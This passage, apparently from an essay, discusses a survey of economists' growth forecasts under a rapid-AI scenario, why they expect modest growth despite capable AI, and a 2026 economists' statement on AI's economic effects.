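Economists were far less sure about growth in the rapid scenario than about growth in the future in general. Their 80% range for 2050 in that scenario ran from 1% to 7%. If a typical economist gives the scenario a 14% chance, and growth above 7% a 10% chance within it, the chance of both is 1.4%. That is well below the 20% at which MacAskill's bet on 15% growth breaks even.

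The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, so respondents had not seen the year's main advances, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic. They would probably give the rapid scenario a higher probability now. That alone would not lead them to forecast explosive growth, because their median growth forecast assuming the rapid scenario was only 3.5%.

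### Why the disagreement persists

Karger and colleagues found that different views about AI's economic effects explained more of the variation in long-run forecasts than different views about AI progress did. This contradicts the common explanation that economists predict modest growth because they underestimate AI. Differences within each group were also larger than those between groups, so "economists against technologists" is a misleading description, at least of the people surveyed. The median employee of an AI company in the survey expected growth of 2.5%, while Dario Amodei has spoken of 10–15%.

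The economists' written reasons suggest why the idea of very capable AI did not sway them. Many compared it with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others cited an ageing population, trade wars, or the years it takes to build power plants and robot factories. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These reasons make sense if AI is another tool that firms must learn to use, but they are much weaker if AI is a new supply of workers that can build more of themselves, as most models of explosive growth assume.

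The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly relied on scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh everything else. Some thought the world might change so much that US GDP would no longer be a useful measure. A few economists instead argued that GDP would probably fall if most people stopped working. That would follow only if machines were still poor replacements for workers, since in models where machines do all the work, output does not depend on how many people have jobs.

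Economists have become more vocal about AI since the survey ended. In July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and other economists organised a statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios reports that it had more than 200 signatories at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and soon approached 2,000. The statement says that AI could transform the economy significantly and rapidly and bring "major gains in living standards" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*). People can sign such a statement without expecting growth of 30%, or even 5%. Acemoglu, who has long argued with Brynjolfsson about how much AI will raise productivity, says they "actually agree on many things".
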